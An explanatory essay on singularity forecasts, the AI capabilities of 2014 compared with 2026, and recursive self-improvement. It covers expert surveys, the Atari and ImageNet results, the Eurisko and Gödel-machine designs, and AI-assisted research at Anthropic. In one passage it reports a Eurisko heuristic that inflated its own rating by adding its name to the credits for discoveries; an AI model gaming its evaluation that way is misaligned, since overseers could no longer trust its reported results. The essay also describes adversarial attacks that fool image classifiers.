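| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% |
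| All | 170 of about 550 | 2040 | 75% |

Across the whole sample, the median year for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2022, and for a 90% chance it was 2075. The median respondent saw only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years. The typical respondent therefore did not think that a singularity had begun, but only 4% said that the chance of high-level machine intelligence would never reach 50%.

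The sample has an obvious weakness. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 respondents came from the list of leading AI authors, while 72 had attended the conferences on artificial general intelligence, and that this second group was the keenest to reply. Their optimism is no surprise, since they had chosen a conference devoted to building such machines. But taking only the most-cited authors moves the median by just ten years, from 2040 to 2050. The low response rates are harder to correct for, because nobody knows what the 71 most-cited authors who did not answer would have said.

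The respondents also had no clear view of how such a machine would be built. When asked to pick one or more approaches that might contribute most, 48% chose cognitive science and 40% chose artificial neural networks, the method behind most of the advances since. None of the most-cited authors chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in a computer, but 46% of the group from the artificial general intelligence conferences did.

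Müller and Bostrom obtained unpublished answers from a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College that marked fifty years of AI research. Of 123 people there, 41% thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. The later respondents were clearly less doubtful, although the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

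Forecast dates have moved less since 2013 than one might expect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 authors in 2023 and asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a much harder standard than doing most professions at a typical human level. The combined forecast, based on answers from 1,714 of the authors, gave a 50% chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey only a year before.

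The newest large survey is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which collected answers in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave 2047.

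The most-cited authors surveyed in 2013 and the experts surveyed in 2026 both named 2050. But that was 37 years away for the first group and 24 for the second, and the 2026 definition requires much better performance, though it leaves out physical work. The 2026 figure also assumes that the milestone will be reached before 2100. Allowing for the 20% chance that it won't be, the probability reaches one half somewhere in the late 2050s. Müller and Bostrom had remarked that predictions about AI tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, whenever they are made. The 2026 median fits that pattern almost exactly, which is a reason not to read too much into it.

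*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of other faults in such surveys. Researchers who are optimistic about their field may be more likely to take part, and rewording a question can change the answers substantially. However, when recent forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly been too cautious. In an earlier round, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed, although the problems change over time and later sets may be harder.

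In a spring 2026 survey, the experts forecast the length of software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluator METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

Some forecasters expect much earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 forecasting exercise gave a median date of 2030 for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task. Their combined forecasts of that year's benchmark scores were about right. But the participants were self-selected, and one year of accurate forecasts about test scores is weak evidence that they can predict when AI will surpass people at everything.

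## What could the AI systems of 2014 do?

By Vinge's definition, the singularity requires a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual field. In 2014 the best AI systems came close to human performance at a few tasks, such as naming the main object in a photograph, and beat people at some simple video games. Each did one narrow job, and none could hold a conversation with a four-year-old.

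Most of the progress came from deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations with adjustable numbers, often millions of them, called parameters. To train one on photographs, researchers give it a picture, compare its answer with the correct label, and calculate how a small change in each parameter would have reduced the error. They make those changes and repeat this over millions of pictures. Nobody has to write down what a dog looks like, so the same method can work on any task with enough examples and a way to measure mistakes.

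### Photographs and faces

The standard measure of progress in image recognition was an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Research groups trained their programs on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, then ran them on new pictures whose labels the organizers kept hidden. A program had five guesses per picture and needed only one to be correct. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, before deep learning, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). It fell to 16.4% in 2012, when a deep network called AlexNet won, and to 6.7% in 2014, when Google's GoogLeNet won.

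The organizers also tested people, as Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. One annotator practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% of them wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same pictures. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 pictures and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8% on that sample. The "human level" that people quote for this contest is therefore the score of one well-practised person, and someone without practice would probably have made more errors than GoogLeNet.

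The first annotator and GoogLeNet made different mistakes. About 37% of the annotator's errors came from confusing closely related things, such as the contest's 120 or so kinds of dog, and another 24% came from not knowing that a category existed. GoogLeNet was good at identifying dogs, and it had an advantage in a contest that rewarded remembering many names. About a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem or the sunglasses on a standing person, and the annotator made no errors of that kind. GoogLeNet also had trouble with sketches, statues, plush toys and colour-filtered photographs.

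A harder task in the same contest was to find every object from 200 categories and draw a box around each one. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best entry for each category, which overstates what any single program could do, and the average precision was still only about 39% for man-made objects and 51% for natural ones, out of a possible 100%. Programs in 2014 were much worse at listing the objects in a photograph than at recognizing its main subject, which was nearly a solved problem.

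Facebook had similar success with faces. In *DeepFace*, Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) trained a network on four million pictures of more than 4,000 people. It was 97.35% accurate at judging whether two pictures from a standard set, taken in everyday conditions, showed the same person. Its error rate was more than a quarter lower than that of the best earlier system, and the researchers described its performance as closely approaching that of humans. The network had nine layers and over 120 million parameters, all used for recognizing faces.

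### Seven Atari games

DeepMind, the company that Musk named in his warning, applied deep learning to choosing actions instead of recognition. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained networks to play seven games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Each network took in the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and estimated how many points the program would go on to collect after each possible joystick action.

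The program learned these estimates by trial and error. It usually took the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes took a random one, which let it discover new moves. It stored what happened and kept retraining on random samples of these records. If an action won *r* points and led to a new screen, training pushed the estimate for that action towards *r* + γ*Q*, where *Q* is the program's highest estimate for any action on the new screen and γ is a discount that makes later points count for less. Over repeated training, the effect of a reward spread back from the scoring move to the earlier moves that made it possible.

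| Game | Network's average score | Expert human's score | Network as a share of human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 168 | 31 | over 5 times |
| Enduro | 470 | 368 | 128% |
| Pong | 20 | −3 | won where the human lost |
| Beam Rider | 4,092 | 7,456 | 55% |
| Space Invaders | 581 | 3,690 | 16% |
| Q*bert | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10% |
| Seaquest | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6% |

The network did best where quick reactions are enough. Mnih and colleagues explained its three worst results by saying that those games need a strategy that extends over a long time. It also learned slowly. The human scores came after about two hours of play, while the network trained on ten million frames per game, which is at least 46 hours at the console's normal speed. (The human, of course, arrived with a lifetime of experience of moving objects.)

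The result impressed people because the researchers used the same design and settings for all seven games and told the program nothing about any of them. They made one small exception, for Space Invaders. The program normally looked at only every fourth frame, which made the game's blinking lasers invisible, so the researchers let it look at every third.

### Translation and captions

Two Google papers from late 2014 applied deep learning to language. One of them, *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014), used a pair of networks to translate English into French. The first network condensed the English sentence into 8,000 numbers, and the second turned these into French, one word at a time. The researchers trained the networks on 12 million sentence pairs for about ten days.

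They measured the results with BLEU, a score for how closely a translation's words and phrases match a human translator's version. Five of their systems working together scored 34.8. The method was new and fairly unrefined, but it beat a respectable older program based on phrase statistics, which scored 33.3. The best system of the year scored 37.0. The new system's vocabulary was limited to 80,000 French words, and in one published example the surname of an Audi board member came out as a placeholder for an unknown word. The researchers also found that feeding in the English sentence backwards raised a single system's score from 25.9 to 30.6, but they had no complete explanation for it.

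Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014), in *Show and Tell*, replaced the network that processed English with one that processed photographs, so that the system "translated" a picture into a sentence. In a version of the paper revised in April 2015, the system's captions scored 27.7 on BLEU for one large set of photographs, while captions by people scored 21.7. But human raters, scoring captions for another set from 1 to 4, gave the system's an average of 2.37 and people's 3.89. A caption scores higher on BLEU when it uses the expected words, and a system trained on thousands of captions is good at producing them. Its first-choice caption was a sentence from the training data 80% of the time.

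### Watson, Siri, test cars and Eugene Goostman

Hawking and his co-authors had pointed to AI already in public view. IBM's Watson beat two champions at *Jeopardy!* in 2011, though it answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. Apple's Siri handled spoken requests for reminders or the weather and often passed anything else to a web search. Google's test cars drove on public roads with a person ready to take over, and relied on detailed maps the company had prepared in advance. These systems were useful, but each could do only the kind of job it was built for.

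In June 2014, the press reported that a program had passed the Turing test, which sounded much closer to general intelligence. Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had proposed in 1950 that a machine might count as thinking if people who exchanged typed messages with it could not tell it from a person. The University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014) announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had become the first to pass, at an event at the Royal Society in London. According to an account by one of the 30 judges in *Communications of the ACM*, each judge typed to a person and a program side by side for five minutes and then had to decide which was which. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odessa, and 10 of the 30 judges took it for a human, one more than needed to reach the organizers' pass mark of 30%.

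Critics rejected the result. The Conversation pointed out that Turing's original proposal had no 30% pass mark. His machine would win if the interrogator guessed wrong as often with the machine as with a human in its place. The 30% comes from a forecast Turing made about the year 2000. In a side-by-side comparison, judges facing a perfect imitation would be wrong half the time. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) reported another objection, that the character excused poor answers because nobody expects a 13-year-old Ukrainian to know everything or to write perfect English.

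The program's history weakens the claim at least as much. Goostman had fooled 25% of judges in 2008 and 29% in 2012, so the "milestone" was a gain of about four percentage points in two years by a program that was already old. In RUSSOFT's *Did ‘Eugene Goostman’ Pass the Turing Test?* (2014), its creator, Vladimir Veselov, says that it "simply imitates a human" and was not a leap forward for AI. The episode is evidence of how easily people attribute a mind to a chat partner and has almost no bearing on deep learning.

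### What the networks could not do

The successful networks had little ability to carry a skill from one task to another. DeepMind used one design for seven games but trained a new network for each. Breakout and Pong both involve bouncing a ball off a paddle, but a network that had mastered Breakout had to learn Pong from scratch. One important exception was the captioning system that Vinyals and colleagues built from a network already trained on ImageNet by others, which helped the system considerably with new pictures. Researchers could therefore reuse what a network had learned about images in general, but they had to choose what to reuse and build the new system around it.

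The networks also failed in ways that no person would. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong answer. They found a nearly invisible change that worked for every network and picture they tried. In their examples from AlexNet, the network labeled every altered picture in a randomly chosen set an "ostrich". When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified about half correctly, but tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as large reduced its score to zero. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks trained on different data, so the fault was not specific to one network.

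Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with meaningless images, changing them at random, and keeping whatever made a network more confident that it was looking at, for example, a baseball. The results were abstract patterns that no person would recognize, yet AlexNet labelled many of them with more than 99% confidence. The "baseball" had red stitching and the "starfish" had orange on blue. The network had learned which features distinguish a baseball from the 999 other categories, and those features were enough without the rest of the ball. When the researchers retrained digit-reading networks to reject the fooling images, they could soon make new images that fooled the retrained networks.

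These tests showed that a near-human score did not mean that a network recognized objects as people do, so an observer could not assume that it would have the other abilities that go with human sight. The tests were arguably harsh, since nobody can run the same search against a human brain and such patterns hardly ever occur in ordinary photographs. The networks did classify normal pictures accurately.

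### Two tests from 2008

The 2008 special report by Zorpette and Horgan contains two tests written before any of these systems existed, so they could not have been designed to dismiss or inflate the systems' results.

*Sizing up the coming robotics revolution* (2007) records four childhood abilities that Brooks had set as research goals for robotics. He returned to goals based on children in a later essay, *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV*. In his examples, a two-year-old can recognize football boots as shoes without having seen any before. A four-year-old can follow a conversation through accents, background noise and interruptions, and can work out what a foreigner meant by an ungrammatical sentence. A six-year-old can tie shoelaces, pick up a playing card and handle an unknown object inside a pocket. An eight-year-old understands that if someone takes a chocolate bar from a drawer while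 her mother is out of the room, her mother will still think it is there.

The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008), in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, proposed the other test, in which a machine must describe a picture concisely. Their example was a frame from the film *Repo Man* that shows a man pointing a gun, another man raising his arms, and bottles on shelves. The machine should conclude that this is a robbery in a liquor shop and explain that the second man has his hands up because of the gun. To pass, it would have to describe any picture so well that a human judge could not tell its answers from a person's.

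| Test | 2014 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition of a two-year-old | Close for the main object in a photograph; poor at finding every object | Met for ordinary pictures; tailored changes can still fool networks |
| Language of a four-year-old | Failed: the best-known chat program survived by evasion | Met in writing, and well beyond; speech in a noisy room is a harder case |
| Dexterity of a six-year-old | Failed | Robots can do some of the tasks; the full range is unproven |
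| Social understanding of an eight-year-old | Failed: none of the leading systems attempted it | Met for situations described in words; less certain among people in a room |
| Koch and Tononi's picture description | Failed: raters clearly preferred captions by people | Met for most pictures; "any picture at all" is a stricter standard |

A single general-purpose model can now converse, write software and work on research mathematics, whereas each system of 2014 did one task. Mathematics is the strongest evidence that such models do more than repeat their training data. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs the same month that VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s. These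 proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent, a quantity defined for any square grid of numbers, becomes unmanageable as the grid grows. Both have versions in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. None of these results could have been copied from training data, whereas the captioning system of 2014 could often reuse a sentence from its own.

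None of this required hands, so dexterity has to be checked separately. By Brooks's account, a robot in 2008 could do at most one of the six-year-old's tasks, and only with a very particular object. By 2024, Google DeepMind had trained a two-armed robot to tie shoelaces, which is one of his examples. But demonstrations of practised tasks can't show that a robot has the full range of a child's dexterity, especially with objects it has never handled. A machine could therefore meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI and still fail Brooks's test.

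Brooks had suggested that evolution might have built higher intelligence on these childhood abilities. If machines had to follow the same order, research mathematics would have come last, but AI reached it without first acquiring a six-year-old's manual dexterity. His list is still a good test of whether a machine has general human ability, but it was a poor guide to which abilities machines would gain first. In Zorpette and Horgan's report, he also wrote that he strongly suspected true artificial intelligence would not arrive before 2030, and by his own four-part standard that forecast still stands.

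Koch and Tononi intended their test to detect consciousness, but the later success proves less about that than they hoped. They believed that consciousness depends on how much information a system integrates as a single whole, which is a fact about its internal structure, but their test measures only its answers. They had themselves observed that machines learned to play chess and to chat, abilities once thought uniquely human, without showing any sign of consciousness. Describing pictures may be another such ability. The test has proved much better as a measure of image understanding, which they called one of the great unsolved problems of AI.

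### Were the results of 2014 early signs?

Deep learning is still the basis of the leading AI systems. Today's language models, like the 2014 translation system, produce text one piece at a time, choosing each piece based on what came before. The ImageNet error rate fell to 3.57% in 2015, below that of the trained human annotator, and to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organizers retired that part of the contest. In 2020, researchers reported success in 57 Atari games, according to *Learning to Play* (2026). After more than a decade of proposed attacks and defences, tiny changes to a picture can still fool a network, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) tries to explain why.

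Some researchers correctly predicted the next advances. Russakovsky and colleagues expected that people would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best image classifiers. Vinyals and colleagues expected their method's lead over hand-built systems to grow with larger training sets. But these forecasts concerned photographs and captions, and neither group claimed that the same approach would lead to general intelligence.

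The ImageNet figures also give some support to Musk's remark that AI was growing at a pace close to exponential. The winning error halved about every two years from 2010 to 2014 and continued to fall at almost the same pace until 2017. But as Walsh warned, the shape of such a curve depends on what one measures. The same results expressed as accuracy are 71.8% in 2010, 93.3% in 2014 and 97.75% in 2017, a curve that appears to flatten. Both measures cover only the abilities that the contest tested.

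The range of the results was a better reason for optimism in 2014. Within about two years, a single method, neural networks, had matched or approached the best specialized programs in image recognition, face matching, video games, translation and captioning. Anyone who read the published papers together could have inferred that the method was unusually general and that more data and computing power would improve it. Few experts had expected as much, and most of those in Müller and Bostrom's survey had not listed neural networks as a promising approach.

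But there were also good reasons for caution, including one that Mnih and colleagues describe. About twenty years earlier, a neural network called TD-Gammon had learned backgammon by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level. Attempts to repeat this with chess, Go and checkers were less successful, and many researchers decided that backgammon was a special case, perhaps because the dice forced the program to explore. Someone who had predicted in the early 1990s, on evidence similar to DeepMind's, that game-playing machines were about to become general would have been wrong for two decades.

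Koch and Tononi had also come close to the answer without recognizing it. In 2008 they praised MIT's layered, neuron-like vision systems, which rivalled the best alternatives, but called them very brittle because they performed worse when moved from cloudy New England to sunny California. They correctly predicted that software would very soon label thousands of common objects. But they assumed that a program would not connect a gun and a terrified customer with a robbery unless somebody explicitly programmed that rule. This was a reasonable view of the software they knew, but it proved wrong because larger networks learned such connections from examples.

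So an observer in 2014 had good reason to expect human-level AI sooner than before, but not to say it was near. How near it was depended on whether larger networks would keep gaining new abilities or only score better on the old tasks, and nobody yet had the data to tell.

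## Had any system begun to improve its own ability to improve?

By 2014, programs could rewrite their own code, tune learning systems and run laboratory experiments, but none became better at improving itself as a result. By late 2026, AI was speeding up AI research at the leading companies, under human direction. It is still unknown whether each speed-up leads to another, as an intelligence explosion requires.

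### The loop and its imitations

Good's argument describes a loop in which a system proposes a change to its own design, builds the changed version, tests it, and keeps the change if the test shows a gain. The new version then starts the next round. For the gains to compound, the new version has to be better at proposing and testing changes, as well as at the job it does for its users. A program that rewrites itself into a stronger chess player has completed one round, but playing chess well does not help it write chess programs, so it starts the second round no better at improving itself than it was in the first.

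In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) distinguished self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Self-modification changes a program's code without making the program better, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to escape detection. Self-improvement makes a program perform better, but the procedure that finds the improvements stays the same. In recursive self-improvement that procedure improves too, so the system might switch to a completely different algorithm several times. Buying more hardware doesn't count. Adding memory may make a system faster, but to meet the definition the system would have to invent a faster kind of memory.

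Yampolskiy's example of a self-improvement loop that soon stops is a compiler, a program that turns human-written code into machine instructions. Some compilers also make the code run faster, and since a compiler is itself a program, it can process its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. This fits the popular description of a machine that repeatedly uses its improved version to improve itself further. The gains stop because each pass makes the compiler faster without giving it new ways to optimize code.

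Yampolskiy posted his review in February 2015, so it roughly reflects the state of the field in 2014. He called recursive self-improvement purely theoretical and said no working software was known to exist.

### How far each candidate got

The most ambitious attempt, Eurisko, was already more than thirty years old. Douglas Lenat developed it at Stanford around 1980 to work with heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding promising ideas. He stored the heuristics in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so Eurisko could apply them to one another and create new ones. It designed a strange but effective fleet for a space-war game and won a national tournament in 1981, then won again the next year under changed rules. But Lenat went through its results by hand, pruned the bad ones, and gave himself more than half the credit for the victory. One heuristic earned a high rating by adding its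 name to the list of creators of valuable discoveries. Lenat concluded that the program lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and in 1984 he turned to Cyc, a huge database of common sense that people would enter by hand.

As Eurisko's self-promoting rule showed, any system that changes itself needs a reliable way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Yampolskiy pointed out that nearly every change is a trade-off. If one version is better at chess and the other at poker, it is unclear which is more intelligent. Nobody knew how to write a test for abilities beyond the tester's own. Small errors that do no immediate harm might also pass from version to version and build up until the system fails.

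Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003 and still only a design in 2014, deals with the difficulty by allowing a rewrite only after the machine has proved that making the change now will bring more reward than continuing to search. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for rewrites. In theory, this is full recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy grouped it with brute-force methods that are sure to find a better program if one exists but need an impractical amount of computing. The machine would also have trouble proving that a successor that reasons the same way is reliable, because by Löb's theorem a consistent and sufficiently powerful mathematical system cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

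Genetic programming was in wide use. It starts with a population of programs, scores them on a task, and breeds new ones by combining and randomly altering the best. Yampolskiy classed it as ordinary self-improvement. A person writes the scoring rule, and the breeding procedure does not change during the run. After the easy gains, improvements become rarer and smaller.

Automatic tuning came closest to doing an AI researcher's work. Training adjusts a neural network's parameters, but someone has to choose other settings beforehand, such as how large each correction should be. In 2012 Jasper Snoek, Hugo Larochelle and Ryan Adams published a method that builds a statistical model of how a network's errors depend on these settings and uses it to decide which combination to try next. On a standard collection of small photographs, the settings it found gave an error rate of about 15%, three percentage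 points lower than with an expert's settings. But the improved network could only classify photographs, not tune anything, and people still decided which settings to search.

Two other candidates were loops that ran through the physical world. Engineers had used software to lay out and check chips for decades, and the new chips went into the computers that ran the next version of the software, so the first loop had repeated many times. But people wrote the new design methods and developed the manufacturing processes, while faster computers mostly ran the existing methods more quickly. If computers had been taking over chip design, the number of transistors on a chip should have doubled in less and less time, but the doubling time stayed near two years. The second candidate was Adam, a robot scientist that Ross King's group built at Aberystwyth University in Wales. Adam formed hypotheses about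 which yeast genes produce certain enzymes, planned experiments, ran them with its own laboratory equipment and interpreted the results. In 2009 the group reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses and found support for 12. These discoveries about yeast didn't make Adam better at doing science.

The tuning program, the chip software and Adam did useful work, but what they produced did not improve the systems themselves. Eurisko and the Gödel machine could in principle change their own methods of improvement, but Eurisko couldn't reliably recognize a good change, and the Gödel machine couldn't find a provable one in a practical amount of time.

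Yampolskiy also considered an argument that no such machine is possible. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, and then rewrites itself so that it can. Since the rewriting could count as part of solving the problem, the program was able to solve it all along, which contradicts the assumption. The same reasoning would prove that students never learn anything. It fails because a program that could eventually solve a problem after changing itself may still be unable to solve it now.

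### When does improvement run away?

Even a working self-improvement loop need not cause an intelligence explosion. Suppose a system's ability, *I*, improves at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *c*·*I*^*p*, where *c* sets the overall pace and *p* describes how strongly greater ability speeds up further improvement. Doubling the ability doubles the speed of improvement if *p* is 1, raises it by only 41% if *p* is 0.5, and raises it by 183% if *p* is 1.5.

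If a system starts with an ability of 1 and *c* is 0.2 a year, its ability after *t* years is (1 + 0.1*t*)² for *p* = 0.5, e^(0.2*t*) for *p* = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1*t*)² for *p* = 1.5.

| Year | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 1 | *p* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 9 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
| 10 | 4.00 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 50 | 36 | about 22,000 | – |

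*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general condition for ability to become infinite. If *p* stays above 1, this happens no later than *I*₀^(1 − *p*)/(*c*(*p* − 1)), where *I*₀ is the starting ability. In the example, this is 1/(0.2 × 0.5), or ten years. If *p* is 1 or less and *c* stays within bounds, ability never becomes infinite. In practice, when *p* is above 1, growth keeps accelerating until electrical power, memory or data transfer runs short.

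Superintelligence is possible even if the exponent *p* is 1 or less. In the example, ability reaches 100 times its starting level after 9 years if *p* is 1.5, after 23 years if *p* is 1, and after 90 years if *p* is 0.5. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose argument Yampolskiy summarizes, assumed only that greater intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next system. That corresponds to *p* = 1 if the rounds follow one another continuously. Ability would then grow far beyond the human level, but without the sudden runaway that many people associate with the word "singularity".

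In principle, anyone with a long enough record of a system's ability can estimate *p*. Taking logarithms turns the equation into a straight line, log(d*I*/d*t*) = log *c* + *p* log *I*, whose slope is *p*. In the right-hand column of the table, ability rises from 1 to 4 in five years. The speed of improvement rises eightfold over the same period, from 0.2 to 1.6 a year, so *p* is log 8 divided by log 4, or 1.5. Jafari and colleagues propose measuring this slope over a moving window of time and testing whether it exceeds 1 by more than the measurement error.

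There are three practical problems. The first is that the three curves are nearly identical early on. Jafari and colleagues give a formula for how much data is needed to tell them apart. If the typical errors in the logarithm of the speed are as large as the spread in the logarithm of ability, it takes about 25 measurements to distinguish *p* = 1.5 from *p* = 1, and about 155 to distinguish *p* = 1.2 from *p* = 1. A company that releases a handful of major models a year would need years to collect that many measurements.

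Another problem is that *c* does not stay constant. A company may improve its models faster because it hires more researchers or buys more chips, even if its AI contributes nothing. Jafari and colleagues therefore split the total exponent into a part from better algorithms and parts from computing, data and energy. If more capable AI earns money that buys more computers, that feedback counts towards the total. But this is an economic loop whose speed is limited by factories and power stations, while Good's argument concerns the part from better designs.

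The hardest problem is the scale of measurement. Jafari and colleagues wrongly state that the slope does not depend on it. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the slope, but adding the same number to every score does. If 9 points were added to every score in the example, ability would rise from 10 to 13 while its speed still rose eightfold, and the estimate of *p* would jump from 1.5 to about 7.9. Their preferred scale sets ability to zero at a reference date, where the logarithm is undefined. A claim about *p* is therefore of little use unless the scores have a natural zero, and most AI scores don't.

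### Walsh's doubts and Yampolskiy's replies

Walsh's halving example showed that endless self-improvement can add up to a limited total. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but gave six reasons for doubting that it would lead to runaway self-improvement. Yampolskiy (2017) answered each of them in *The Singularity May Be Near*, although he had listed much the same objections himself two years earlier.

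Walsh first argued that faster chips alone won't produce higher intelligence, just as a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy replied that nobody has run the experiment, and that a dog might learn to play decent chess given thousands of years of training. He added that a 1980s processor, which is too slow to recognize live speech, could do so if it were fast enough. The processor is the better example, but it also needs the right program. Later experience with language models has supported both men, because extra thinking time helps a system that is already good enough to use it. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, letting a model reason step by step before it answers has drastically increased its capabilities, but GPT-4 was the first of the company's models to make good use of such reasoning.

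He next disputed the belief that human intelligence is a tipping point. Human intelligence is one part of a spectrum that begins with cockroaches, and nobody has explained whether a machine must pass the average human level or that of the cleverest person ever. Yampolskiy appealed to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a person with unlimited time and paper can compute the same functions as a universal computer. Universality makes the human level special, but doesn't show that it is a tipping point. A home computer from the 1980s, given unlimited memory, is universal in the same sense, and no such computer began to design its successors. In 2015 Yampolskiy had given a reason to think that human intelligence might even be too low for self-improvement. People have access to their own source code, DNA, and still don't understand how it produces their minds.

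Walsh thought one of his best arguments was that skill at a task differs from skill at improving oneself. Deep learning had become much better at recognizing speech and objects, but this had not improved deep learning itself, and people had worked hard for every improvement in the method. Yampolskiy answered that a superintelligence would by definition be better than people at everything, including AI research. That is true but assumes the machine already exists. He conceded that Walsh's objection was probably the strongest of the six. Walsh was right about the systems of his day, since a network that classified photographs could not help its designers. His objection has weakened more than the others since 2016, because a language model that writes software can help develop the next one.

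Yampolskiy observed that diminishing returns can still add up to an unlimited total, as the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on eventually exceeds any number. A self-improving system therefore doesn't have to stay below some bound, but this doesn't show that its progress would run away. The sum takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10, so if every round of improvement takes equally long, progress soon becomes imperceptible. The time each round takes matters as much as the gain it brings. If the first round takes a year, the second a quarter of a year, the third a ninth, and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into about 20 months, and the total gain becomes infinite by then. Walsh added that the problems may get harder faster than the system gets better, which is Allen's complexity brake, and Yampolskiy could reply only that increasing returns were just as possible.

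Walsh also argued that intelligence may have limits, set either by physics or by something like the constraint that seems to hold human social groups to between 100 and 250 stable relationships. Nothing guarantees that such limits lie far above human ability. Yampolskiy reasonably thought they might be so distant that growth would still look like an explosion. He also suggested, less plausibly, that the constants of physics might be changing. His 2015 review describes a more interesting limit, proposed by the computer scientist Matt Mahoney. Anyone can reconstruct the *n*th version of a self-improving program by running the original through *n* rounds, so the new version can contain only about log *n* more information than the first. After a million rounds, that is about 20 bits. But a program can gain skill without gaining much information. The rules of chess fit on a page and determine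 perfect play, so a program can become a far better player just by working out their consequences. The limit also does not apply to a system that learns from experiments or from people.

The last objection came from the theory of computation. Some problems are undecidable, meaning that no program can solve every case, and for others the work grows so fast that even exponential improvement cannot keep up. Yampolskiy replied that a superintelligence need not solve such problems, because there are plenty of others. That reply is enough to answer Walsh, but Yampolskiy's further suggestion that new kinds of computer might escape these limits is weaker, since a quantum computer cannot solve undecidable problems either.

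Neither Walsh nor Yampolskiy estimated *p*. Walsh showed that a runaway doesn't follow from self-improvement alone, and Yampolskiy showed that the known obstacles don't rule one out. Settling the question would have required data on machines that do AI research, which nobody had in 2014 or 2017.

### AI research at Anthropic in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, and people supervised the work. The increase also doesn't prove that the work got faster, because a machine might take over a task and do it no faster than a person did. But if the estimate is even roughly right, Claude was leading about a quarter of the work by August, and no system of 2014 could have led any of it.

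The evaluator METR measured how fast Anthropic was improving its models. Its staff worked inside the company from August 12 to October 29, with access to training data, results from unreleased models and interviews with employees. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

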